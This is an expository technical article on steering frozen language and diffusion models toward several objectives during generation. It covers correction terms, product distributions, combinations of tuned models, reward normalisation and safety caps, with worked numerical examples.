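# Composing several alignment objectives at sampling time

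## How a model is steered while it generates

Composing alignment objectives at sampling time means steering a trained generative model (the *base model*) toward several goals for its output (the *objectives*) while it generates that output, without changing its weights. For example, a developer may want a chatbot's answers to be both helpful and safe, or an image generator's pictures to match the prompt and look good. At every step of generation, the developer adds one *correction term* per objective to what the base model has computed, and generation continues from the result. Researchers publish most of this work under the names "inference-time", "test-time" or "decoding-time" alignment.

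These models can be steered while they generate because they build their outputs gradually. Each intermediate step produces a *partial sample*, such as the first half of a sentence or a picture still covered in noise, and a correction can be applied to it.

### Writing token by token, and removing noise step by step

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *N-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, describes the standard cycle. The model takes the prompt and everything written so far as input and computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The software divides the logits by a temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. It then converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Finally, it draws a token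 at random with those probabilities and adds it to the input for the next step. Generation stops when the software draws a special token that marks the end.

The probability of a whole response is the product of these next-token probabilities, as the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains. For example, a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. The model cannot compute this number for every possible response, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> responses of just ten tokens. Changing the distribution over whole responses therefore requires either changing the next-token probabilities or sampling finished responses and choosing among them.

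Diffusion models generate mostly images, but also protein structures and other data, and they work on the whole output at once. In training, developers add random noise to clean images, at levels from slight to total, and teach a neural network to remove it. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and have the network remove a little at a time. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a coarse-to-fine process, in which rough structure appears early and detail late.

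What the network learns can take several equivalent forms, and the useful one here is the *score*: the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image at a given noise level. In plainer words, the score gives, for every pixel, the direction and size of the nudge that would make the noisy image more probable. It is closely tied to denoising. If the noise is simply Gaussian with variance σ², the score equals the average clean image consistent with the noisy one, minus the noisy image, divided by σ². A network that predicts clean images well has therefore learned the score too. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, give the form that a denoising step takes when the step size δ is small:

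$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \delta\left(\tfrac{1}{2}x + \text{score}(x)\right) + \sqrt{\delta}\,\varepsilon$$

Here x is the current noisy image and ε is fresh random noise. The score is the only learned part of the formula, so it is the natural place to add a correction.

### Rewards

To steer a model toward an objective, a developer must express it as a *reward*, a function that takes a finished output and returns a number, higher for better. For helpfulness, the number usually comes from a reward model, a network that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of responses. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the objective is to generate a certain class of output, such as pictures of dogs, the reward can be the logarithm of the probability that a classifier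 assigns to that class. Uehara and colleagues, who focus mainly on protein design, also use the output of physical simulations, for example of how tightly a protein binds its target.

Developers most often use a reward model to retrain the base model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust the weights to raise the average reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Sampling-time steering uses the same reward but leaves the weights frozen.

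### A correction term at work

For language models, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the usual token-level rule as a sum. For each candidate next token,

$$\text{adjusted value} = \log p_{\text{base}}(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) + w \cdot r(\text{text so far} + \text{token})$$

where r is the reward and w its weight. A softmax then turns the adjusted values back into probabilities. Since adding to a logarithm is the same as multiplying the thing inside it, the rule multiplies each token's probability by exp(w·r) and rescales.

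Suppose a user has asked about combining two medicines and the response so far is "You should". To keep the arithmetic simple, this example has only three possible next tokens, and their rewards are invented. Each weight is 1 unless the heading gives another value.

| Next token | Base probability | Safety reward | Helpfulness reward | Safety added | Both added | Both added, safety weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
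| take | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| ask | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| wait | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The safety term alone makes "ask" the most likely token, but it also raises the probability of "wait", which is safe but not very useful. Adding the helpfulness term lowers the probability of "wait" again. Doubling the safety weight changes only one number and makes "take" less likely.

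The example requires rewards for a response only two or three words long, but a reward model trained on complete responses is often inaccurate on incomplete ones, as Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PARM*. They describe an earlier method, GenARM, that trains a separate reward model for each objective to score the next token directly. At every step, GenARM adds the weighted sum of those token rewards to the base model's log-probabilities. The user chooses the weights, which sum to one.

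In diffusion models the correction is a gradient. The idea is clearest for a class label. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a noisy image given the label "dog" is proportional to the probability of the image times the probability of "dog" given the image. Take logarithms and then gradients, and the rule becomes an addition:

$$\text{score given the label} = \text{score} + \text{gradient of } \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{noisy image})$$

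In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on noisy images and used its gradient to push each denoising step toward the chosen class. This technique is now called classifier guidance. Lai and colleagues note that a weight of 1 on the gradient gives the true score for that class. Larger weights make the images fit the label more closely but usually reduce their variety.

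A one-dimensional example shows the effect of adding a reward's gradient to the score. The "image" is a single number, and the base model's outputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1. With almost no noise left, the score at x is −x, a pull toward 0 that grows with distance. If the reward is equal to x, so that larger numbers are better, its gradient is 1 everywhere. The corrected score is then 1 − x, which pulls toward 1 and is exactly the score of the same bell curve moved one unit to the right.

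Most reward models score clean images, and scoring noisy ones would require training an extra classifier. In current practice, which *RadAG* (2026) summarises, the network instead predicts the finished image from the noisy one at each step, and the reward model scores that prediction. The software calculates how the score would change with each part of the noisy sample, then adds this gradient, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the denoising step. With several objectives, it adds a gradient for each. Every gradient adds computation because it requires a backward pass through the reward model and the whole image generator at every step.

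### Why developers steer instead of retraining

The main advantage of combining objectives at sampling time is that their weights stay adjustable, whereas retraining a model on a fixed mix of rewards builds that mix in. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) argue in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that retraining an image model for every weighting a user might want is impractical, because the number of models needed grows exponentially with the number of objectives. If weights are set in steps of ten percentage points, three objectives allow 66 weightings and five allow 1,001.

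Requirements also change after release. Chittepu and colleagues mention new applications, new groups of users and revised safety rules, any of which can force another round of training. Their method treats harmfulness as a cost and subtracts a multiple of it from the helpfulness reward. They find the right multiple with a quick search on a small set of prompts, so a stricter safety budget requires a new multiple but no new training run. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) also makes objectives easy to change, with a reported switching time of 0.05 milliseconds. It chooses between candidate continuations, whereas the rules above add terms to log-probabilities. Steering can also keep hardware needs low. Lin and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to steer a frozen language model with 65 billion.

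Training does not fix the zero point or scale of a reward model's scores. Karmakar and colleagues show that when a system ranks candidates by a weighted sum of raw rewards, each objective's influence is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores. Two objectives with equal weights can therefore have very unequal effects unless the developer first puts their rewards on a common scale.

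A simpler way to use a reward without retraining is best-of-N sampling, which generates several complete outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no rewards for partial samples, and it did better than the token-level methods in the experiments of Chittepu and colleagues. Uehara and colleagues warn that it becomes very inefficient when high-reward outputs are rare, because the base model has to produce one by chance. Correction terms are meant to make such outputs more likely.

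### The argument for adding terms

Developers who add correction terms usually aim to sample from the *product distribution*, which multiplies the base model's probability for each finished output by one factor per objective, then rescales the results to sum to one. The argument that simply adding the terms achieves this depends on four premises.

1. The product distribution expresses what the objectives jointly require.
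2. Terms that add for finished outputs also add at every step.
3. The estimated terms are accurate enough to add.
4. The sampler reaches the target.

If all four are true, a developer can write one term for safety and another for helpfulness, add them during generation, and expect outputs that are both safe and helpful.

Premise 1 concerns what people want, so no calculation about sampling can settle it. Multiplying factors is one way to combine objectives, and it favours outputs that do well on all of them. But it also lets a high reward on one objective make up for a low reward on another. A developer who regards safety as a strict requirement may not want other rewards to make up for low safety, however high they are.

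Premise 2 is appealing because taking the logarithm turns the target's product into a sum, so each new objective adds one term. This certainly holds for finished outputs. But for a half-written response or a noisy image, each term has to account for everything the partial sample might still become. Chittepu and colleagues state that token-level rules only approximate the target for whole responses.

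Premise 3 is about estimation. The *exact correction*, the term that would make every step follow the target, requires averaging the exponentiated reward over all the ways of finishing the partial sample. Uehara and colleagues describe this average as a look-ahead function because it predicts from an unfinished sample how well the finished one will do. Nobody can compute it for a large model except in special cases. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) explain in *Are we really tilting?* that practitioners replace it with an average over a few predicted endpoints, often very few because each one takes computing time. Adding terms for several objectives means adding several such estimates and any errors they contain.

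On premise 4, a reasonable adjustment at each step does not guarantee the right final distribution. Lai and colleagues point out that guided sampling generally misses its target distribution even when the scores and numerical integration are perfect. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) attributes the poor results of combining image models to the sampler, not the models.

Adding correction terms works only if all four premises hold, and a bad output seldom shows which one is false. Suppose a chatbot steered for safety and helpfulness begins to refuse harmless questions. The product distribution may favour refusals. A better sampler would then only match that distribution more closely, so the developer should change the rewards or their weights. If the distribution is fine but the safety reward model misjudges half-written answers, the developer needs better estimates.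 If the rewards and the estimates are both sound, the fault lies in the sampler or in how the terms combine from step to step, and changing the weights may reduce the refusals without fixing it.

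## The product distribution that summed terms aim at

If p<sub>0</sub>(y) is the base model's probability of a finished output y, and r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>n</sub> are the rewards, the product distribution is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_0(y)\, \exp\big(\lambda_1 r_1(y) + \dots + \lambda_n r_n(y)\big)$$

The number λ<sub>i</sub> sets the strength of objective i, and exp(λ<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>(y)) is its factor. Z is the sum of the unscaled values over all outputs, so dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. For a language model, everything here also depends on the prompt, which these formulas omit.

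Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, with these base probabilities and factors:

| Response | Base | Helpfulness | Safety | Style | Base × factors | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt full answer | 0.4 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Careful full answer | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Joke | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

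The unscaled values sum to Z = 2.1. The careful answer does well on both helpfulness and safety, though it isn't the best response on either, and it ends up with more than half the probability. The blunt answer's two strong factors cancel exactly (4 × 0.25 = 1), so its probability falls only because other responses gain.

In logarithms, the target is

$$\log p^*(y) = \log p_0(y) + \lambda_1 r_1(y) + \dots + \lambda_n r_n(y) - \log Z$$

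For the careful answer, the three log-factors are 1.10, 0.69 and 0, which sum to 1.79. The last term, log Z, is the same for all four responses, so a developer can add the objectives in any order, and rescale after each one, without changing the result. For images, the gradient of log Z is zero, so the score of the target is the base model's score plus the weighted gradients of the rewards. These results apply only to finished outputs.

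### Where the formula comes from

The formula is the solution to the RLHF problem of raising the average reward without drifting too far from the base model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why the limit on drift matters. If a developer maximises the average reward alone, the best distribution puts all its probability on the single highest-reward output. In the example, the model would give the careful answer every time. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, and in practice it makes the text repetitive and less fluent.

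The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

KL(p‖p<sub>0</sub>) is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of how much more probable each output is under p than under p<sub>0</sub>, on a log scale. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and p<sub>0</sub> generally changes its value.

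Let R(y) be the weighted reward w<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub>(y) + … + w<sub>n</sub>r<sub>n</sub>(y), and let β be the price of drifting. The developer wants the distribution p that maximises

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,R(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular way to tune language models on preference data, sets out the solution in full. First, put both terms under one sum and move the reward inside the logarithm:

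$$J(p) = -\beta \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)\,\exp(R(y)/\beta)}$$

The denominator is the target before rescaling. Replacing it with Z·p\*(y) gives

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when p equals p\*. So p\* is the unique best distribution, with λ<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>i</sub>/β. Any other distribution falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from p\*.

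In the four-response example, let each reward be the natural logarithm of its factor, and set every weight and β to 1.

| Distribution | Average weighted reward | KL from base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Always the careful answer | 1.79 | 1.61 | 0.18 |
| Target | 1.12 | 0.38 | 0.74 |

With this β, always giving the careful answer is worse than leaving the base model unchanged. That changes if β, the penalty on drift from the base model, is low enough. Halving β squares every factor, which raises the careful answer's probability from 0.57 to 0.85, and this probability approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

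*Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that adding a constant to the reward, even one that differs from prompt to prompt, leaves the target unchanged, because the constant cancels when dividing by Z. A reward model's zero point therefore doesn't affect the target, but its scale does, since doubling a reward has the same effect as doubling its λ.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence. On this reading, tuning a model's weights and steering it during generation are two ways of approximating the same distribution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) extends the reading to training on automatically checkable rewards, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, where only the source of r differs. It adds that the training algorithms in use optimise stand-ins for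 J(p), so a model tuned with them comes close to p\* at best.

### Building the target from tuned models

A developer may have a separate tuned model for each objective and no access to the rewards. If the tuning worked perfectly, model i has the distribution

$$p_i(y) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\; p_0(y)\,\exp\big(r_i(y)/\beta\big)$$

Raising each model's probabilities to the power w<sub>i</sub> and multiplying them gives

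$$p_1(y)^{w_1} \cdots p_n(y)^{w_n} \;\propto\; p_0(y)^{\,w_1 + \dots + w_n}\,\exp\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". If the weights sum to one, the right-hand side is exactly the target for the weighted reward. In other words, the weighted geometric mean of the tuned models is the model that training on the weighted reward would ideally produce. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, build their method on this case and allow negative weights as long as the sum stays at one.

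When the weights sum to something other than 1, the base model's probability is raised to the wrong exponent. Suppose that a fluent sentence is 1,000 times as likely as a garbled one under the base model, and that both get the same rewards. If the weights sum to 2, the ratio becomes a million, and samples concentrate on text that was already likely under the base model. If the weights sum to one half, the ratio falls to about 32, and garbled text becomes much more common.

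The remedy is to put the base model back in with the missing exponent. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, give the general formula:

$$p^*(y) \;\propto\; p_0(y)^{\,1 - (w_1 + \dots + w_n)}\; p_1(y)^{w_1} \cdots p_n(y)^{w_n}$$

With three tuned models at weight 1 each, the base model has exponent −2, so the developer divides by the base model's probability twice. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also combines one model per reward by multiplying and dividing, but it divides by a separate "negative" model.

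The four-response example shows how much the exponent matters. Perfect tuning for helpfulness alone would give the responses probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.04 and 0.08, in the order of the first table. Tuning for safety would give 0.07, 0.27, 0.53 and 0.13, and tuning for style 0.44, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.11. There are several ways to combine the three models:

| Response | Target, all weights 1 | Plain product | Geometric mean, weights ⅓ | Average |
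|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt full answer | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Careful full answer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Refusal | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Joke | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The plain product multiplies the three models' probabilities without dividing by the base model's. It therefore counts the base model's preference for the blunt answer three times, which gives that answer the highest probability even though the rewards favour the careful one.

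The geometric mean correctly counts the base model once, but it applies each reward at only a third of its strength. That is right if the developer wants the average of the three rewards, but too weak if the developer wants their sum, and the blunt answer again comes first. Requiring the weights to sum to one therefore fixes both the role of the base model and the total strength of the objectives. Hamidieh and colleagues separate the two with an extra strength setting, which multiplies the combined change from the base model and has the same effect as lowering β. Setting it to 3 turns the geometric mean in the table into the target.

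This setting was necessary in practice. Some of the training recipes discard the scale of the reward, so a model trained on a mix of rewards moved about as far from the base model as a model trained on a single reward. A weighted average of the single-reward models moved less, because their changes partly cancelled.

The identity also requires all the models to share the same base model and β. A model tuned with half the penalty has twice the log-ratio to the base model, so it needs half the exponent. Perfect tuning is the hardest condition to meet. But Hamidieh and colleagues point out that every tuned model is the exact optimum for *some* reward, namely β·log(p<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>) plus a constant. The formula remains exact for those implicit rewards. If tuning for safety mainly taught a model to refuse, the combined reward will include a reward for refusing.

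### Multiplying experts or averaging them

Models were being multiplied together long before the method was used for alignment. Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, proposed modelling complicated data by multiplying the probabilities from several simple models, which he called experts, and rescaling the result. One expert might assign low probability to sentences whose tenses disagree, and another to sentences in which a singular subject lacks a singular verb. A sentence with either fault gets a low probability overall, however high its probability under the other expert. Hinton traces the weighted geometric mean to earlier research on pooling the opinions of human experts. In a longer paper, *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, Hinton (2002) notes that an expert can be any positive function, not just a probability distribution. An exponentiated reward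 therefore qualifies.

The main alternative is a *mixture*, which averages the probabilities. To sample from a mixture, the software picks one expert at random and uses it to generate the whole output, so an output can be common even if only one expert gives it a high probability. The last column of the table above shows the equal mixture of the three tuned models. The refusal is more likely than the careful answer there because the safety model gives it a high probability, which low probabilities from the other models cannot cancel. Someone who asked for responses that are both helpful and safe would receive some that are helpful and others that are safe.

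Hinton's own objection to mixtures was that a mixture can never be sharper than its sharpest component, whereas a product can be much sharper than any of them, since each expert can narrow down a different aspect of the output. But products are hard to sample from. The most direct method, which Hinton describes, is to have every expert draw an output independently and repeat until they all draw the same one. The three tuned models in the example would agree about once in 26 attempts, and with realistic numbers of possible responses they would almost never agree. This method also samples from the plain product, which counts the base model three times.

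*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes both rules as compromises between models. The two rules differ only in how they measure the distance between the combined distribution, q, and each model's distribution, p<sub>i</sub>. The weighted geometric mean minimises the weighted sum of KL(q‖p<sub>i</sub>), which heavily penalises q for giving probability to outputs that are very unlikely under even one model. The weighted average minimises the weighted sum of KL(p<sub>i</sub>‖q), which penalises q for giving too little probability to outputs that are likely under even one model.

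They illustrated the product by giving GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". For each of 200 completions, they multiplied the probabilities of the whole completion under the two prompts. Carl Sagan scored high, while James Baldwin, a likely completion for the author prompt, scored low. The products correlated at 0.958 with the probabilities under a single prompt that asked for a physicist and author. This toy case uses very short completions, but it supports the interpretation that the product favors completions that fit both prompts. In their larger text-generation tests, multiplying probabilities also consistently did better than averaging them.

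Products also have a practical advantage for diffusion models. Du and colleagues point out that the experts' scores are enough to define a product but not a mixture. The score of a product is the sum of the experts' scores. The score of a mixture is their weighted average, with weights that depend on how probable the image is under each expert, and a standard diffusion model does not compute those probabilities.

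### Conditioning on several attributes

Developers of image generators often arrive at a product by another route. They want images that have several attributes at once, such as a certain object and a certain style, and they have a model of the images with each attribute separately. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, derive the rule. For an image x and two attributes c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub>,

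$$p(x \mid c_1, c_2) \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(c_1 \mid x)\,p(c_2 \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid c_1)\,p(x \mid c_2)}{p(x)}$$

The first step assumes that the attributes are independent given the image, so once the image is known, learning that it has one attribute gives no further information about the other. The second step applies Bayes' rule to each attribute. When the independence assumption holds, conditioning is a special case of the target, with log p(c<sub>i</sub>|x) as the reward and each λ equal to 1. Two conditional models with weight 1 together count the base model twice, and dividing by p(x) corrects for this as before.

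*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the equivalent rule for combining two probability estimates of the same yes-or-no question. Suppose the starting probability is 0.1 and two independent pieces of evidence would each raise it to 0.3. Multiplying the two odds and dividing by the starting odds gives a probability of 0.62. Without the division, the result is 0.16, lower than either estimate, because the low starting probability is counted twice. Averaging gives 0.3, which would be right if the estimates described alternative cases and only one of them applied.

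The independence assumption is weaker than it may appear. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, observe that it holds automatically when the image determines whether each attribute is present. For example, beaches and sunshine often occur together in photographs, but the rule is still exact if the photograph alone determines whether each is present.

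Interpreting the product as the base model conditioned on passing each check fails when the attributes are uncertain judgements with a common source of error. In the extreme case, a developer adds an exact copy of the safety reward, which squares the safety factors in the target. In the four-response example, this raises the probability of a refusal from 0.19 to 0.38 and leaves the careful answer at 0.57. The result is still the optimum for a reward that counts safety twice, but it is no longer that conditional distribution. Forecasters who pool expert opinions have the same problem. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) states that a weight of 1 for every expert is exactly right when their evidence is independent given the outcome, but recommends much smaller weights in most cases because experts' evidence usually overlaps.

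A trained model may violate the assumption even when the real attributes satisfy it. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained diffusion models on coloured handwritten digits, where each image plainly shows both its digit and its colour. They compared two ways of generating images, giving the model both labels at once and combining the scores for each label by the rule above. The table gives the percentage of images with the right digit and colour.

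| Combinations in the training data | Asked for together | Scores combined |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally common | 99.98 | 98.15 |
| All, unequally common | 99.98 | 86.10 |
| Some missing | 33.14 | 7.40 |

Adding scores during denoising introduces its own errors, which may also make the combined scores less accurate. But Gaudi and colleagues measured how far the models' implied probabilities for digit and colour departed from independence, and the departure grew from the first row to the last.

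No choice of factors can give probability to an output that the base model never produces. The conditioning rule is even more restrictive, because it gives zero probability wherever either conditional model does. Bradley and colleagues demonstrate this with models trained on images of simple scenes, each containing a single object. They combined the models for several locations, using the model of all training images as p(x), and hoped to get one object at each location. The combination typically failed to do this, and some images contained no object at all. Liu and colleagues had succeeded at a similar task, placing three objects with an accuracy 24% higher than the best alternative, but their training scenes contained up to five objects. A model conditioned on an object in one place had therefore been trained on scenes with objects elsewhere.

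## Whether the product expresses the objectives

Even if a sampler could draw from the product distribution exactly, the developer might still dislike its outputs.

### A high reward can make up for a low one

In the four-response example, the blunt full answer is the least safe, but it keeps 19% of the probability because its helpfulness cancels its poor safety.

This compensation is reasonable for many objectives. Most users would accept clumsy style in a more useful answer. A developer who wants safety to act as a veto can instead give dangerous answers a factor of 0, or equivalently a reward of minus infinity. If the blunt answer gets a safety factor of 0, the remaining values sum to 1.7 and the careful answer's probability rises from 57% to 71%.

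Doubling the safety weight, which is the same as adding a second copy of the safety reward, cuts the blunt answer's share to 2% but doubles the share of refusals. The extra weight rewards the refusal for being safer than the careful answer, even though the careful answer was already safe enough.

A weighted sum of rewards sometimes can't select a balanced response, whatever the weights. Suppose one response has a helpfulness reward of 4 and a safety reward of 0, another has 0 and 4, and a balanced one has 1.5 on both. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, the first two score 4w and 4(1 − w). At least one of these is always 2 or more, while the balanced response always scores 1.5, so it never comes first. Karmakar and colleagues give the general rule in terms of the Pareto frontier, the set of trade-offs where no objective can improve without another getting worse. For each candidate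 on the frontier's convex hull, some choice of weights selects it. The balanced response is on the frontier, but it lies below the straight line between the other two, so it is not on the hull.

### Weights depend on the scale of the rewards

Swiss-Knife, the system that Karmakar and colleagues built, shows why an objective's influence depends on the spread of its scores as well as its weight. At each step a small language model proposes seven continuations, and one scoring model per objective rates them all. Let m<sub>k</sub> be the mean of objective k's seven scores and s<sub>k</sub> their standard deviation, or spread. The score of candidate i is then m<sub>k</sub> + s<sub>k</sub>z<sub>k</sub>(i), where z<sub>k</sub>(i) is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. The weighted sum becomes

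$$\sum_k w_k r_k(i) = \sum_k w_k m_k + \sum_k (w_k s_k)\, z_k(i)$$

The first sum is the same for all seven candidates, so it cannot affect their ranking. In the second sum, the effective weight of objective k is w<sub>k</sub>s<sub>k</sub>, not w<sub>k</sub>.

The median spread in the experiments was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights, harmlessness would therefore have about 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty 9%. Subtracting each objective's mean and dividing by its spread before applying the weights gives every objective the same spread, so a reward model's scale and zero point no longer matter.

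To test this remedy, Karmakar and colleagues switched it off and ran 60 prompts with seven sets of weights. Honesty, as rated by a language model, fell from 0.66 to 0.41 and quality from 0.79 to 0.60, while safety hardly changed. The spreads predict this order of effects. However, switching off the remedy also removed a second normalisation, which balances the combined reward against another part of the selection rule, so the mismatch between objectives may not explain all of the decline.

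In the main comparison, on 120 prompts, Swiss-Knife's overall score was 0.797, against 0.750 for the strongest baseline, the base model with no steering. The four other methods scored lower than the base model. The score is the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty, so it is low if any of the three is low. Most of Swiss-Knife's gain was in quality (0.80 against 0.70), and it was slightly less safe than the base model. Its continuations come from a separate instruction-tuned model, which may explain part of the gain.

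These results give little evidence that users can control the trade-off. Changing the weights moved Swiss-Knife's overall score by 0.028, while the base model's score, which does not depend on the weights, varied by 0.030. With all the weight on honesty, the honesty score was 0.649, lower than the 0.694 that two mixed weightings achieved. Steering also reduced generation speed from 24.5 tokens per second to 2.1.

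Normalising within each batch also has drawbacks. If all seven candidates are almost equally safe, dividing by the tiny spread makes trivial differences in safety count as much as large differences in helpfulness. If all seven are harmful, the least harmful still gets a good safety score. A developer can avoid both problems by measuring each reward's mean and spread once, on a large set of responses, and using those numbers throughout. This also keeps the target a fixed product distribution, whereas normalising each batch changes the effective weights from step to step.

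### Making a sum act like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but transform each reward first. For every objective they choose a reference response, and they count an output as good if people would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r<sub>ref</sub>), where r<sub>ref</sub> is the reference's reward and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−u</sup>). Like the conditioning rule for image attributes, the method assumes that judgements on the different objectives are independent given the output, so the log-probability of being good on all of them is a sum:

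$$R(y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(y) - r_{i,\text{ref}}\big)$$

With this reward and β = 1, the product distribution is the base model conditioned on the output being good on every objective.

In their worked example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two objectives, while another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Summing raw rewards multiplies the *odds*, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 for the first response and 0.82 × 99 = 81 for the second, so the target doesn't favour either. Summing transformed rewards multiplies the *probabilities*, which gives 0.81 and 0.45, so the target favours the first, more balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

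Unlike odds, which can grow without limit, a probability cannot exceed 1. An answer with a 1% chance of counting as safe therefore has a combined factor of at most 0.01, however helpful it is. This is weaker than a veto, because the base model may already give that answer a high probability. The cap also limits the effect of tiny improvements. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference multiplies the raw factor by 10 but the transformed one by only 1.01.

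The developer still has to choose the references, which take over the role of the weights. With a lower reference for safety, responses reach the flat part of the curve sooner, so helpfulness has more influence on the result. When aligning a model for harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used the 85th percentile of the base model's own responses to each prompt. For both objectives together, they chose lower percentiles, which they say are probably not optimal.

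The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in RLHF and in best-of-N sampling with up to 191 responses. The weighted sums used helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9. A response counted as a success if it beat the base model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, according to a larger reward model that wasn't used in the steering. The best-of-N result is more useful here because best-of-N involves no training that could go wrong, so it mostly tests the choice of reward. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt gave worse results than raw rewards.

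### Limits on harm

A developer can also state a limit and calculate the weight from it. Chittepu and colleagues set λ this way, where λ is the multiple of the harmfulness cost that they subtract from the helpfulness reward. They maximise helpfulness, with the usual penalty on drift, subject to a cap on the average cost, and the solution is a product distribution. As λ rises, the average cost falls at a rate equal to the cost's variance divided by β. Because the average cost never rises with λ, a quick search can find the λ that just meets the cap.

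In experiments with best-of-N sampling, smaller values of λ exceeded the cap and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The pattern held for two models with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, however, changing λ made little difference. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for two dedicated scoring models, so both ratings largely measured one overall quality.

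A cap on average harm can still allow a very harmful response, because the average covers all prompts and responses, and many harmless responses can offset it. For a given λ, the target also lets a response's helpfulness make up for its harm.

Unlike a fixed weight, a limit lets the developer stop sacrificing other objectives for safety once there is enough of it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) offers some evidence that it makes sense to speak of enough safety. The researchers generated 20 responses per prompt with a 7-billion-parameter model, scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0, and had GPT-4 judge whether they were harmless. Above a score of −12, it judged over 90% of them harmless. Their method, SITAlign, maximises one reward while keeping the expected value of the others above such thresholds, and it recalculates the weights at every token. If the next token is likely to meet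 the safety threshold comfortably, the weight on safety drops to zero. With a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign beat the multi-objective decoding of Shi and colleagues by 22.3% in how often GPT-4 rated its responses at least as helpful as the alternative. But its thresholds also apply to averages, and a score that leaves up to 10% of responses harmful would work poorly as a veto even if every response met it.

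Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025) apply a similar approach to diffusion models in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*. They set a minimum average for each reward and look for the distribution closest to the base model that meets every minimum. The result is again a product distribution, with weights that come from the minimums.

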